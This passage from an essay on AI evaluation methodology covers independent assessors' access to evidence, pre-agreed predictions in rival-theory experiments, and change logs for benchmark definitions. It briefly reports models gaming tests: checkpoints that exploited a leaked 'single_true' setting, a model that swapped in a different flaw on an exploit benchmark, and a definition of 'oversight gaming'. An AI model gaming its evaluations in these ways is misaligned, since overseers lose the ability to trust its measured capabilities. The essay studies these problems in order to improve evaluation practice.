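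Putting the decision to a vote doesn't solve the problem either. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June, he wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit. The photographs were public, and many news outlets called the outfit a suit, but holders of a digital token, whose votes settle disputed markets, decided that it wasn't one. Critics pointed out that token holders could bet on the markets they judged.

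An outside judge also needs access to the evidence. Anthropic gave METR private data and interviews with staff, but kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was still able to disclose when a conclusion relied on redacted material.

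Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The same article quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's reading of the evidence without publishing the causes.

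### Predictions agreed in advance

A large experiment on consciousness shows the benefits and limits of having rivals agree on a test beforehand. The Cogitate Consortium reported it in *Nature* in 2025, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and they expect to find it mainly at the back of the brain's cortex. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with an important role for the prefrontal cortex at the front.

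Supporters of both theories helped design the study and committed to their predictions before anyone collected the data. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded brain activity using magnetic resonance imaging, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and electrodes already implanted in patients with epilepsy.

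| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | At the back | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both, but the prefrontal cortex held little about some features |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | Bursts when it appears and disappears | Lasting activity at the back; generally no burst at the end |
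| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between front and back |

Some of each theory's predictions were confirmed, but at least one important prediction of each failed. The dispute continued, partly because each side could protect its theory in the way Duhem described. Supporters of the workspace theory can say that participants had no reason to notice when an image vanished, so its disappearance may never have become conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory can say that the electrodes covered too little of the cortex to detect the synchrony. Further experiments could test both replies.

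The dispute was also partly about definitions. After the team presented its first results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their objections was that the study's predictions did not follow from the theory's core ideas. The two camps had agreed on which brain activity would count for or against each prediction, but the wider field had not agreed on how much of a theory a failed prediction should refute, or on what makes a theory scientific.

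An AI programme can use the same design and add the missing agreement on how to interpret the results. Each side could predict the scores on a reasoning test and also record what it will conclude about "reasoning" from a high score and from a low one.

### The costs of fixing a definition

Once a definition and its test are public, developers can optimise for the test. ExploitBench asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that training data had inflated the score and built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. A programme can often replace its questions in the same way while keeping its definition fixed so that results can be compared.

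New questions do not help if the definition itself is too narrow. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) distinguishes this problem from Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it, because it drifts away from a target that is assumed to stay the same. Kalaitzidis argues that a benchmark can change the target, because researchers come to understand a capability as whatever the benchmark detects. They then build systems that suit the benchmark, and the gap between the capability and what the benchmark measures becomes hard to see.

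Dupoux and colleagues propose "autonomous learning", in which a system would keep learning from the real world without people managing its training. Kalaitzidis argues that the proposed tests still reward reaching a set level of performance on fixed problems. A system whose weights never change after training might pass them without learning in the intended sense.

Kalaitzidis proposes deriving the test from the claim. Designers first specify which mechanism the capability requires, then reject any benchmark that a system without that mechanism could pass. This helps people who define learning by its mechanism, but it would assume a definition that anyone who defines learning by results rejects. Deciding whether a system has a given mechanism can also raise another dispute over definitions, as it did with the Clock and Pizza networks. And a single worked example can't show how often benchmarks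 narrow a concept in practice.

Kalaitzidis says it would count against the method if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well. A programme could run that comparison. At each revision, it could add one definition from a critic of the current test and measure how well each definition predicts performance on new tasks. The programme could then adopt a better concept without having to abandon its standard whenever someone objects.

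A fixed definition can also serve the interests of whoever wrote it, which is why DAF-AGI includes an audit of authorship. The audit matters most where a small change would reverse a verdict. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model predicts which altered virus shells will package genetic material successfully. OpenAI set a provisional correlation threshold of 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. The same score would exceed a threshold of 0.500. OpenAI says it took expert advice and expects to revise its methods and thresholds. Such revisions are reasonable for new tests, but readers need to be able to see each one.

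An assessment programme can keep a dated change log that labels corrections to results separately from revisions to definitions. The public change log for the Astra system card contains both kinds. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its account of "oversight gaming" to explain that a model must act on its reasoning about how it is being graded, in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. This clarified what counts as an instance, so it could change a verdict even if every transcript stayed the same. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. This changed the results but did not change the definition.

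When a definition changes, testers should apply both the old and new versions to at least one set of results, as physicists compared mercury and air thermometers over the range where both worked. OpenAI did something close to this when it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a later model improved or the test became easier.

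Testers should also publish the final results of any test they retire. OpenAI dropped a protein-binding test after some earlier checkpoints found a setting with "single_true" in its name, which revealed that each problem had exactly one right answer. It still reported Astra's score of 0%, far below the 30% threshold, so readers can see that it did not drop the test to hide a pass. OpenAI also says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra. A dated public draft would let outsiders check such claims.
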